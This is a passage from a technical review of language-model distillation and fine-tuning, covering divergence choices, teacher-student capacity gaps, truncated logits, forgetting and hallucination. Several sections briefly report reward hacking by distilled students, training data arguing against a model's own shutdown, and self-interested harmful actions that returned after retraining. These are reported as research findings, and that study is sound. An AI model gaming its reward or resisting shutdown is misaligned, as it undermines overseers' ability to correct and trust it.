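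The MiniLLM paper tested seven students, with 120 million to 7 billion weights, on five sets of instructions and measured how much their answers overlapped with reference answers. Averaged over the five sets, the largest student scored 29.7 with MiniLLM, 27.5 with either standard logit distillation or sequence-level distillation, and 26.6 with SFT on human answers and no teacher. MiniLLM gave the best average for all seven students. Standard logit distillation did worse than SFT on human answers for four of the seven, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. MiniLLM students were also better calibrated than other distilled students. On film review classification, their calibration error was 0.10, against 0.19 for logit distillation and 0.24 for sequence-level distillation, although the teacher's was only 0.025.

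These results don't isolate reverse KL's contribution to the gain, because MiniLLM also changed the source of the training text. Gu and colleagues credit part of the improvement to lower exposure bias. With the new method, small students sometimes repeated phrases to which the teacher gave high probability, a form of reward hacking, and the loss favored short answers so strongly that students wrote empty ones. To prevent both problems, the researchers corrected for length and sampled text from a mix of the two models' probabilities, with a 20% weight on the teacher's.

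Forward KL can do better when the training text is ordinary documents. Busbridge and colleagues used a teacher with 1.82 billion weights to train a student with 546 million, once with each form of KL. The student's cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of human-written text, was lower with forward KL (2.42) than with reverse KL (2.70). Forward KL was likely to win on this measure because cross-entropy measures coverage and is high when a student gives little probability to something people write. A student that commits to fewer options could still write better answers. Forward KL seems the better choice for pretraining, where the student needs a broad base for later stages. The case for reverse KL is strongest when a small student has to give one good answer.

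### The capacity gap

A better teacher may be harder to copy, whichever divergence a developer chooses. Researchers studied this problem in image recognition before language models. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) reported that distillation could fail when the teacher was much larger than the student, and that stopping the teacher's training early reduced the problem. In *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Distillation* (2020), a 14-layer student became less accurate once its teacher grew beyond 32 layers. The mismatch between the two models' outputs kept growing with the teacher, which indicates that the student could not fit the larger teachers. *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019) proposed having the large model teach a medium-sized one, which then teaches the small one.

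Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured the effect in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They summarised their results in a formula for the student's cross-entropy:

$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_T$ is the teacher's cross-entropy, $N_S$ is the number of weights in the student, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $\tilde L_S$ is the cross-entropy the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the experiments. Everything after $L_T$ is the student's shortfall relative to the teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, while the factors in front of it grow as the teacher improves,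 so a better teacher lowers $L_T$ but raises the shortfall. The student improves at first, but eventually the shortfall grows faster than $L_T$ falls, and a better teacher produces a worse student. The formula matched the measured results to within about 1%.

A simplified model in the same paper suggests why this happens. Suppose a task consists of four equally important patterns, each with strength 1, and the squares of the strengths a network learns can add up to at most 2. A teacher that can represent only two of the patterns learns both at full strength. A more capable teacher, which can represent all four, does best by learning each at strength 0.71, which reduces the teacher's squared error from 2 to 0.34. But a student that can represent only the first two patterns now copies them at 0.71 instead of 1, so its squared error rises from 2 to 2.17. This happens because the better teacher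 learns the first two patterns less strongly to make room for two that the student can't learn. Real networks have no such explicit limit, so the model is only an analogy, but Busbridge and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve in small networks trained on an artificial puzzle.

In their language-model experiments, the teacher's size and training time affected the student only by changing the teacher's cross-entropy. A small teacher trained for a long time worked as well as a large one trained briefly if the two predicted text equally well. In more recent experiments, this rule held only for text like the training data. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained 24 teachers, in four sizes and on six amounts of text, and used each to pretrain a student with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens. The teacher's loss predicted how much better the student would fit new text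 from the same source, but it poorly predicted results on other kinds of text and on 15 standard tests.

The strongest teachers didn't produce the largest gains on the 15 tests. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student raised the average test score by 4.3% relative to ordinary pretraining, the one with 3.8 billion weights by 3.5%, and the one with 8 billion by 2.8%. The largest teacher helped most when it had been trained on only 30 billion tokens, raising the score by 4.3%. These differences are small, because the student's baseline score was about 40% and gains of 4.3% and 2.8% are therefore only about 0.6 percentage points apart. Lu and Liu also chose the best of six values of $\alpha$ separately for each result, and call the test scores their noisiest measure. The evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact ranking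 of the teachers.

Even the strongest teachers improved the student over ordinary pretraining, so the capacity gap in these experiments reduced the benefit of distillation but didn't harm the student. Only the weakest teachers, with 0.7 or 1.7 billion weights and 10 billion tokens of training, made the student worse on every measure. Other weak teachers helped when matching them counted for little in the student's training. One with 0.7 billion weights and 30 billion tokens of training, which was smaller than the student and trained on fewer tokens, raised the average test score by 1.3% with $\alpha$ at 0.2. A teacher identical to the student except for its random starting point raised the score by 1.5%.

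### When distillation beats ordinary pretraining

Busbridge and colleagues find that distillation is more efficient than ordinary pretraining under two conditions. First, the teacher must already exist or the developer must have other uses for it, because training a teacher only to produce a single student always takes more compute than training the student directly to the same standard. Second, the student's training budget must stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size, above which ordinary pretraining does at least as well.

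The threshold exists because the teacher only approximates the text the student has to predict. When training text is limited, a full distribution at every position gives the student much more information than a single observed token. With more text, the student can learn how often each continuation occurs from the observed tokens alone, while the teacher's errors remain. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this explanation. After 10 billion tokens, its 300-million-weight student reached a loss of 2.75 with distillation and 2.81 without it. After 100 billion tokens, both versions had a loss of 2.48, though the distilled student still had a higher average score on standard tests, 46.2 against 45.0.

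A comparison at equal amounts of text also leaves out the computation needed to run the teacher. As a rule of thumb, each token takes about six operations per weight when training a model and two when running it. Running Lu and Liu's largest teacher over 50 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.6 times as much computation as training their student on the same text. With the same total computation, the student could have trained without a teacher on about 128 billion tokens. Lu and Liu also trained a model of the student's size without a teacher on 100 billion tokens. Its perplexity on text from the training source was about 8% lower than the student's baseline, while no teacher lowered the student's perplexity by more than 4.3%. A developer with plenty of text and one student to train would have done better without the large teacher. Distillation makes more sense when suitable text is scarce,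 the teacher is small, or the developer can store the teacher's probabilities and use them for several students.

### Incomplete or missing probabilities

The teacher's probabilities are difficult to store because there are so many of them. Anshumann and colleagues at Samsung Research estimate that, with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models, the probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would take up 128 petabytes. They tried the obvious shortcut of keeping only the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, using a 3-billion-weight teacher and 300-million-weight students. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

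| Tokens kept per position | Student's loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 2.81 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 10.6 |
| 12 | 2.87 | 4.7 |
| 25 | 2.82 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 2.80 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.77 | 1.1 |
| All | 2.75 | 0.7 |

Students trained on fewer than 25 of the teacher's top tokens had a higher loss than a student trained without a teacher, and students trained on 25 had about the same loss. This happens because a student's probabilities always add up to one. Suppose the teacher gives its top three tokens 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 and spreads the other 0.40 over thousands of alternatives. If the developer keeps only the top three, training pushes the student toward 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08, with nothing for any other token. The student becomes overconfident and learns nothing about rare continuations. The harm here comes from distorting the teacher's distribution, and matching the full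 distribution avoids it.

Anshumann and colleagues fixed the distortion by choosing which tokens to store at random, according to the teacher's probabilities. Unlikely tokens then appear rarely but receive the right weight on average. Storing about 12 distinct tokens per position gave the same loss as storing all of them. Random sampling also changed the student's parameters in a direction only 4 degrees from that of full distillation, compared with 58 degrees for keeping the top 12 tokens. Busbridge and colleagues found that keeping the top 128 tokens raised the loss by 0.11, but that giving the actual next token in the text 30% of the weight in training removed nearly all of this increase.

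Standard tests can miss the harm that truncation does. In a larger experiment by Anshumann and colleagues, a student with 3 billion weights that learned from its teacher's top 12 tokens had a higher loss than a student trained without distillation (2.50 against 2.37), but it scored better on standard tests (56.6 against 55.6). When a large Llama model judged the students' written answers, the truncated student scored lower (58.0 against 60.2).

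Often the student can't use the teacher's probabilities at all, because the two models split text into different tokens. If one model splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" and the other into "unh", "app" and "iness", the first model's prediction after "un" has no counterpart in the second. Vocabulary sizes also differ greatly, with 32,168 tokens in Busbridge and colleagues' models and about 128,000 in Llama 3. Closed models present a simpler obstacle, since customers generally receive only the text. Gu and colleagues call learning from such models black-box distillation, and the main form of output matching it allows is sequence-level distillation. Even if a provider reveals a few of the top probabilities, a student that trains on those alone runs into the same distortion.

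### Teacher hacking

A student trained on all of the teacher's token probabilities can still learn the wrong things, because the teacher is sometimes wrong. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student can keep getting closer to its teacher while getting further from the truth. They call this teacher hacking, by analogy with reward hacking. In teacher hacking, the student matches the teacher better even on prompts it has never seen, whereas in ordinary overfitting it improves only on its training examples.

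This is hard to test because nobody knows the true distribution of good answers. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore used a third model, which they called the oracle, as a substitute for the true distribution. The oracle was a 3-billion-weight version of Google's T5 model, and the teachers and students had between 77 million and 800 million weights. They first trained both the teacher and the student on a limited number of the oracle's answers, 25,000 for news summaries. They then distilled the teacher into the student using 200,000 further prompts and no more of the oracle's answers. Throughout distillation, they measured the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle.

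When the student trained for 50 passes over one fixed set of the teacher's answers, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. The researchers had defined this pattern as teacher hacking. It did not appear in the first one to three passes over the fixed set, when the teacher wrote fresh answers for every pass, or when the student wrote them and the teacher supplied the probabilities.

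Teacher hacking also depended on the variety of the training data. It got worse when the same total number of answers came from fewer prompts, and it lessened when the prompts stayed the same but each had two or three answers instead of one. A developer without an oracle may still be able to detect teacher hacking by plotting the student's distance from the teacher on a graph with logarithmic scales. The distance fell along a straight line when the answers were fresh, but with the fixed set it departed from that line as teacher hacking began.

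A later theoretical paper, *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), likewise argues that a student's error relative to its teacher can fall while its error on the actual task does not. The experimental evidence comes from small models of an older design, and it measures distance from an oracle, which is not the same as answer quality. Still, fresh answers from the teacher prevented teacher hacking in those experiments, so neither training on text the student had not written nor matching the teacher's probabilities was enough to cause the damage. The damage came from training many times on the same answers. Fresh answers don't correct the teacher's mistakes, however, and they can still pass on hidden traits.

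## How copying can weaken abilities the student already had

Training a student that is already a capable assistant on another model's answers can weaken its unrelated abilities, even when the answers are good. In May 2026, researchers described experiments on this problem in an online forum post. They trained each of several chat models, including some from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on other models' replies to Alpaca, a collection of general chat prompts. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. They then gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests.

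The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that a model can answer with a single token. Some students did much worse than before on MATH-500 and a set of Olympiad problems, which usually take long reasoning. The loss varied widely with the student and teacher, and within MATH-500 it was larger on harder problems. Alpaca contains a few simple math questions, but removing them didn't change the results, so the students weren't just copying bad math.

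Forum posts don't go through peer review, and 200 problems is a small sample. Chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 8 points between two models that each solve about 80% of the problems, so the large drops are better evidence than the exact ranking of the teachers.

### Four possible causes

The students' losses can't all be explained by imitation of a less capable model, the simplest of four explanations the researchers considered. Qwen students also got worse after training on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger models. The researchers also fitted a line relating each student's loss to the gap in ability between student and teacher, and it predicted a substantial loss even for a gap of zero. Most of the relationship came from the Llama models, which were bad at mathematics and also tended to make poor teachers. Without them, the correlation fell to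 0.389.

Erratic weight changes caused by surprising text don't seem to explain the damage well. The perplexity of the teacher's replies, measured with the student's probabilities, only weakly predicted the damage. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher, which had higher perplexity than the chat replies but did much less harm.

To test whether SFT acts like random noise in the weights, the researchers trained students on an equal mix of their own replies, labelled "mode A" in the prompt, and the teacher's replies, labelled "mode B". The students later did worse at mathematics in mode B but not in mode A, whereas random noise would have affected both.

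The researchers favor a fourth explanation, that the student ends up reasoning in an unfamiliar style that it uses badly. A model learns to solve hard problems with its own habits of phrasing, ordering steps and checking results. Qwen models, for example, usually lay out mathematics with headings and typeset equations, but stopped after training on replies from a small Llama model, which rarely uses either. A change of reasoning style would do little harm on MMLU, where the answer is too short to include any reasoning.

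The best evidence for this explanation is how easily the damage can be reversed. Training the weakened students on a few of their own replies to generic chat prompts, written before the damage, usually restored most of the lost performance. Starting a weakened model's answer with text it had written before the damage also helped, and worked much faster for Qwen models than for Llama models. Some Qwen3 models can answer with or without a separate stretch of reasoning. These models lost less ability when they were trained only on replies without reasoning and tested with reasoning turned on.

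In another experiment, the researchers put ten of the teacher's replies into the prompt during training and removed them for the tests, hoping to tie the teacher's style to the prompt that contained them. This prevented some of the loss in a large Qwen model and a DeepSeek model but did little for a 70-billion-weight Llama model and a small Qwen model. Putting another Qwen model's replies in the prompt never helped.

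The researchers consider each piece of evidence weak on its own but the whole compelling. One of their control experiments suggests that "style" needs a narrower definition. They told students to answer like pirates, then trained them to give those answers without the instruction. The students lost almost nothing except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of pirate talk, so an odd voice is harmless in itself. The harm probably comes from changes in how the student breaks up and checks a problem, which the pirate students still did in their own way.

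### Who wrote the reasoning

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the same idea while holding the content of the training text nearly fixed, in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They had GPT-4.1 write answers that expressed concern for animal welfare and, for a second experiment, answers that argued against the model's own shutdown. GPT-4.1 and the student, Qwen3.5-4B, each rewrote these answers to make the reasons more explicit, and the researchers trained one copy of the student on each version.

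Before this training, the student scored 73% to 74% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Copies of the student trained on its own rewrites scored 67% and 69% in the two experiments, while copies trained on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored between 57% and 60%. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, preserved the score about as well as the student's own rewrites did. Scores fell more when the student assigned the text a lower probability, and the drop did not track how capable the model that wrote the text was. De la Fuente and Conmy caution that these three teachers also differ in other ways.

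Student-written text taught both target traits less strongly than GPT-4.1's text, and it prevented only some of the loss on GPQA. In the animal-welfare experiment, the two versions had nearly the same MMLU scores and lost about the same amount on mathematics. In the forum study, by contrast, mathematics scores fell the most, so the reasoning-style explanation doesn't yet predict which test scores will fall.

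Copying can even weaken the skill that a developer is trying to improve. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming solutions from gpt-oss-120b. Its results on two coding tests, LiveCodeBench-Pro and OJBench, fell by 3.25% and 10.02%. They then had the teacher and student take turns within each solution, with the student writing the parts that carry style and the teacher writing the rest. Training on these joint solutions raised the results by 11.25% and 6.68%. Text from the same teacher doesn't harm every student, since Yan and colleagues had obtained large gains in mathematics from it. Qwen3-8B may have been more vulnerable because it had already learned to reason at length in its own style.

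### Tokens that contradict a confident student

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, trace the damage to particular tokens. They use the entropy of the student's distribution, which measures how undecided the student is:

$$H=-\sum_{a\in V}p(a\mid c)\log p(a\mid c)$$

Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.05 to the teacher's next word. It might give the other 0.95 to a single alternative, for an entropy of 0.20, or give 0.05 to each of nineteen alternatives, for an entropy of 3.0. In both cases the SFT loss is 3.0 and the upward push on the teacher's word is 0.95. In the first case, all of the downward push falls on the student's preferred word, while in the second it is split evenly among the nineteen alternatives. Diao and colleagues call the first case a confident conflict. These tokens form a clear cluster in text from people or stronger models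 and are largely absent from text the student writes.

To test whether the conflicts cause forgetting, they excluded every token in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability from the loss. This nearly eliminated the decline on their tests of general ability. A gentler version keeps every token but multiplies its loss by the student's entropy at that token, scaled to between 0 and 1. In the example above, the confident conflict would get a weight of about 0.07 and the undecided case a weight of 1.

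In one test of entropy weighting, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model was trained on 19,000 correct mathematics answers from a much larger Qwen model. Ordinary SFT raised its mathematics average from 68.3 to 69.4 but lowered its general average from 81.1 to 76.5. With entropy weighting, the mathematics average rose to 69.3 and the general average fell only to 80.1. On GLM4, a 9-billion-weight model from another company, the general average still fell from 76.6 to 72.7 with entropy weighting, but ordinary SFT lowered it further, to 70.6.

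Removing tokens entirely hurts performance more. When Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, regardless of their probability, the mathematics average was 65.6, below the student's starting score. Some of the harmful tokens are evidently also needed to learn the task. Another drawback of the method is that it protects the student's confident errors from correction.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) also attributes the harm to surprising tokens. It reports that training on model-written text hurt performance on other tasks less than training on the data sets' original answers, and that masking high-perplexity tokens in the original answers worked about as well. This seems to contradict the forum study, in which surprising lists of numbers did little harm. The difference may be that a student can't confidently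 predict the next number in an arbitrary list, so training on the list doesn't overturn a strong expectation. Comparing how well entropy and perplexity predict damage across the same students would test this directly.

### Learning rate

Masking or down-weighting tokens also makes the overall changes to the weights smaller, which may account for part of the benefit. Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can have a similar effect. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that many reports of severe forgetting come from studies with high learning rates.

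In one study, three models of 3 to 4 billion weights trained on about 10,000 medical calculations with worked solutions. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, the students averaged 55.8% on new medical calculations and 38.1% on general tests of instruction following, school mathematics and coding. At $1\times10^{-6}$, they averaged 53.4% and 69.2%. The fivefold lower learning rate therefore left their medical score 2.4 points lower and their general score 31 points higher. Experiments on classifying shopping results showed a similar pattern.

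Lin and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the damage. If training improves the fit to the target text by $\Delta$, then under their assumptions the fit to general text worsens by at most

$$k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that grow with the influence of low-probability tokens. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so the formula doesn't promise that a low learning rate will prevent all forgetting. A related result says that the largest safe step falls with the square root of the number of low-probability tokens per example. Four times as many such tokens would halve it. This fits the shopping experiments, where students trained only on short labels tolerated the higher learning rate but students trained on written reasoning did not.

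These experiments used the training data that came with the medical and shopping data sets, and the largest student had only 4 billion weights, so they don't show how much of the damage in the forum study a lower learning rate would have prevented. But they are a good reason to check the learning rate first when a student gets worse.

### Drift on the student's own text

SFT can weaken the student even when the student wrote the training text. Thinking Machines sampled replies from Qwen3-32B and trained the same model on them. Every learning rate high enough to be practical lowered the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark.

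In theory, this training changes nothing on average, because teacher and student are the same model and the pushes on each logit cancel out. But each training step uses a limited number of samples. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and seven samples out of ten contain it, the average push is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1, and the weights move. The student now differs slightly from the model that wrote the replies, so the remaining replies are off-policy. Thinking Machines suggest that these small differences accumulate and cause the same compounding errors as training on another model's text.

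Training on the original replies should also move the student back toward its old behavior once it has strayed. This may explain why a declining learning rate keeps the score from falling indefinitely, though the score hadn't fully recovered when training ended. In RL, the student keeps writing new answers as it changes, which is one reason it tends to forget less.

The forum researchers found little or no loss when they trained students on the students' own text. They used LoRA and different tests, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Thinking Machines result. The Thinking Machines result and the partial GPQA losses of de la Fuente and Conmy's students together mean that training on a student's own text is safer than training on another model's, but can still cause losses. Some of the damage after distillation may therefore come from SFT itself, which limits what a before-and-after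 comparison can prove. The cleanest control is a second copy of the student, trained in the same way on its own answers to the same prompts.

### Suppressed or erased

Most of the evidence suggests that the student still has the abilities it seems to have lost. A few chat replies cannot teach Olympiad mathematics, so a student that improves sharply at it after training on them must have kept most of the relevant ability. De la Fuente and Conmy found that training Qwen3-32B on answers written by Claude lowered its GPQA score from about 70% to 48%, and that later training on its own replies to generic prompts brought the score back to 71%. Thinking Machines likewise restored most of a student's lost instruction following by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher.

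LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and so can't erase anything from them. Training that changes all the weights is therefore a harder test of the view that copying suppresses abilities rather than erasing them. When the forum researchers ran this test, the Qwen models recovered fully after training on their own earlier replies, but the 70-billion-weight Llama model remained partly impaired. RL on Olympiad problems restored ability in some students but not in others. Diao and colleagues argue that confident conflicts overwrite what the student knows, but a falling score alone could result from either overwriting or suppression.

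A suppressed ability is still a practical loss, because users get the model with that ability suppressed. Restoring the ability can also undo the intended effect of the training. De la Fuente and Conmy used Claude's answers to train Qwen3-32B to take fewer harmful actions in its own interest. This training reduced the rate of such actions from 40–46% of test scenarios to 2–3%. After later training on the model's own replies restored its GPQA score, the rate was back at 41%.

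### Remedies and what they cost

Mixing in the student's own text from the start works better than adding it later. De la Fuente and Conmy shuffled 2,956 of Qwen3-32B's replies to generic prompts into the 9,963 Claude answers. This preserved nearly all of Qwen's science ability and most of the intended behavior. Replacing those replies with Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not help, so the benefit came from who wrote the replies rather than the extra variety of prompts.

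The table compares this remedy with others. The results for Qwen3-32B come from de la Fuente and Conmy, those for Qwen3-4B from Diao and colleagues, and the averages over three students from Lin and colleagues. Each pair shows the result of ordinary SFT, then the result with the remedy. For Qwen3-32B, the goal is a low rate of harmful actions.

| Remedy | Student | Other abilities | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
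| Mix in the student's own replies | Qwen3-32B | 48% → 69% | 2–3% → 4% |
| Mask the 5% most surprising tokens | Qwen3-32B | 48% → 63% | 2–3% → 4% |
| Have the student write all the training answers | Qwen3-32B | 48% → 61% | 2–3% → 12% |
| Weight tokens by entropy | Qwen3-4B | 76.5 → 80.1 | 69.4 → 69.3 |
| Cut the learning rate by a factor of five | Average of three | 38.1% → 69.2% | 55.8% → 53.4% |

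The rows measure different abilities, so they can't be used to rank all five remedies. The gains also don't simply add up. Combining the student's replies with masking gave Qwen3-32B a GPQA score of 66%, lower than with the replies alone, and raised the rate of harmful actions to 14%. Masking helped less when the researchers trained all of the model's weights, raising GPQA only from 51% to 57%.

The right mixture of new material and the student's own replies depends on how much new material the student has to learn. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 43% but lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 45%. When the student's own chat replies made up 30% of the training text, the IFEval score fell less, to 79%, but the document score also rose less, to 36%. No proportion of chat replies fully preserved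 the original IFEval score, and replies from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved less of it than the student's own did.

LoRA has a mixed record as a remedy. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the student trained with LoRA learned less about the documents and still got worse at following instructions. In the medical experiment at the higher learning rate, students trained with LoRA scored only 26.6% on the target task. In the same experiment, averaging the trained weights with the original ones kept the general score at 64.4%, but the target score was only 40.1%.

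Newer methods do well in their developers' tests but not always in other researchers' tests. Lin and colleagues propose giving less weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability. They report that this raised the general average from 38.1% to 50.2% at the higher learning rate and lowered the target score by 1.7 points. When Diao and colleagues tried the same method on Qwen3-4B, it did slightly worse than ordinary SFT on general ability and 5 points worse on mathematics. Jin, Ni and colleagues instead penalise changes to the main directions of the model's original weight matrices. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, they report a better balance between the target task and other tasks than ordinary SFT achieves.

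### Tests that reveal the damage

Testing only the skill that training targeted will miss most of this damage. A broad test with short answers may miss it too, as MMLU did for the forum study's students. Long problems in mathematics, science and coding are more likely to show a change in reasoning, but IFEval is also worth including because it revealed the damage in the Thinking Machines experiments.

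It helps to count missing answers separately from wrong ones. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained all of Qwen3-32B's weights on Claude's answers, the model gave a final answer to only about 71% of GPQA questions, down from 98% before the training. Allowing longer responses would not have solved this, because the model either answered fairly early or not at all. It was also less accurate than the original model on the questions it answered, so the missing answers explain only part of the drop in its score.

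Sampling many attempts at each problem helps distinguish an unreliable ability from an absent one. If a student has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If it can't solve the problem at all, more attempts don't help. In the forum study, a Qwen model trained on Llama replies did worse on Olympiad problems than it had before that training, but 64 attempts closed much, though not all, of the gap. This test needs problems with open-ended answers, because a student guessing at random on a multiple-choice question will almost certainly pick the right option within 64 tries.

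## Copied answers the student does not know to be true

Output matching can also make a student less truthful, even if every answer it copies is correct. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, argued this in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, which Berkeley News released as the podcast *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The news site The Decoder summarised the lecture, and Goldberg (2023) explains the argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

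Schulman starts from the idea that a model learns its facts in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use them. Suppose a training example contains a question about the genre of Star Wars. The model has already learned the answer, so SFT teaches it to use that fact. Another example contains a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model never encountered the title "Solo" in pretraining, SFT teaches it to produce a title it has no basis for. For this reason, Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would make things up more often.

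Goldberg adds that a student can fit such an example either by memorising the one question and answer, which is harmless but of little use, or by learning a general habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer. The argument applies only to questions that draw on stored knowledge. When the task is to summarise or translate a text, the prompt contains all the information the student needs.

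Copying also trains the student to withhold facts it knows when the teacher answers "I don't know" to questions about them. A large teacher usually knows more than a small student, but a student with newer or more specialised training data will know facts that the teacher doesn't. Both this problem and the reverse arise because the teacher's answers reflect what the teacher knows, and nobody has a list of what the student knows.

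One reader of Goldberg's essay objected that training all of a model's weights could add the missing fact, as pretraining does. Another pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which models trained by SFT hallucinated (stated plausible falsehoods) less than models also trained by RL. But that paper counted invented details in tasks such as summarising a supplied text, which Goldberg's argument does not cover.

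### What a grader pays for a guess

Suppose the teacher knows a person's birth date and the student would guess it correctly 10% of the time. SFT on the teacher's answer raises the probability of that date and lowers the probability of every other response, including "I don't know". It does not take the student's 10% chance of being right into account in determining whether the student should answer.

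Now suppose the student writes its own answers and a grader gives +1 for a right date, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 on average. Abstaining scores higher, so RL makes it more common. The grader needs the correct date but doesn't need information about what the student knows, because the student's own wrong answers provide it.

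The result depends entirely on the payments. If the grader pays +1 for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess is worth 0.1 and an abstention 0. RL then rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this holds for any question and any degree of uncertainty: under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response. They propose charging $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a chosen confidence level. A student whose chance of being right is $p$ should then answer only if

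$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, if } p>t$$

A penalty of 1 sets the cut-off at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. For the student with a 10% chance, any penalty above one ninth of a point makes abstaining the better choice. Kalai and colleagues want the cut-off stated in the prompt so that a model can adjust to it.

Few developers score models this way. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as judge, and its scoring guide may rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. A judge that favors confident prose would also tend to give "I don't know" a lower score.

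Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the effect of the rewards directly. They trained Llama 2 7B with RL on TriviaQA trivia questions and on MMLU. One reward scheme gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. The other differed only in giving 0 for an abstention. At a 10% chance of being right, a guess has an expected reward of −2.5, which is better than abstaining under the first scheme but worse under the second. As the questions became less familiar, models trained with the first scheme guessed more and models trained with the second abstained more.

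RL can reinforce abstaining only if the student sometimes abstains. Goldberg suggests starting with a little SFT on examples of "I don't know", then using RL to teach the student when to say it. He also warns that the student may learn to say it too often.

### Experiments with unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of Schulman's argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using one of Google's PaLM 2 models and short questions built from a database of facts. They first estimated what the model knew by trying ten different prompts for each question and collecting the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt, for a total of 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

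They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown material. Some runs stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes over the data. Others continued for 50 passes, by which point the model reproduced every training answer. The table shows the results of training on one kind of fact at a time. Its last two columns cover only test questions that the model had answered correctly with every prompt before training.

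| Before training, the model was right | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, early stop | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every prompt | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| With some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model got wrong almost half of the questions it had previously answered reliably. It had not learned to abstain, so it gave false answers to these questions. It also got worse at seven types of question that were absent from the training data, so learning where obscure villages are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites other work for a possible mechanism, in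 which learning new facts makes the names in their answers more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

The harm appeared only after many passes over the training data. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and at the early stopping point it had learned few of them. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown examples from a mixed set, accuracy at that point hardly changed. SFT can therefore add missing facts, but slowly, and by the time it has done so the model has become less reliable about other facts.

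Distillation rarely involves 50 passes over the same text. But a developer who collects sixteen answers to each question, as Guha and colleagues did for reasoning problems, would show the student the same fact sixteen times in a single pass. These experiments used a single model and one-line answers, and did not test whether that does similar damage.

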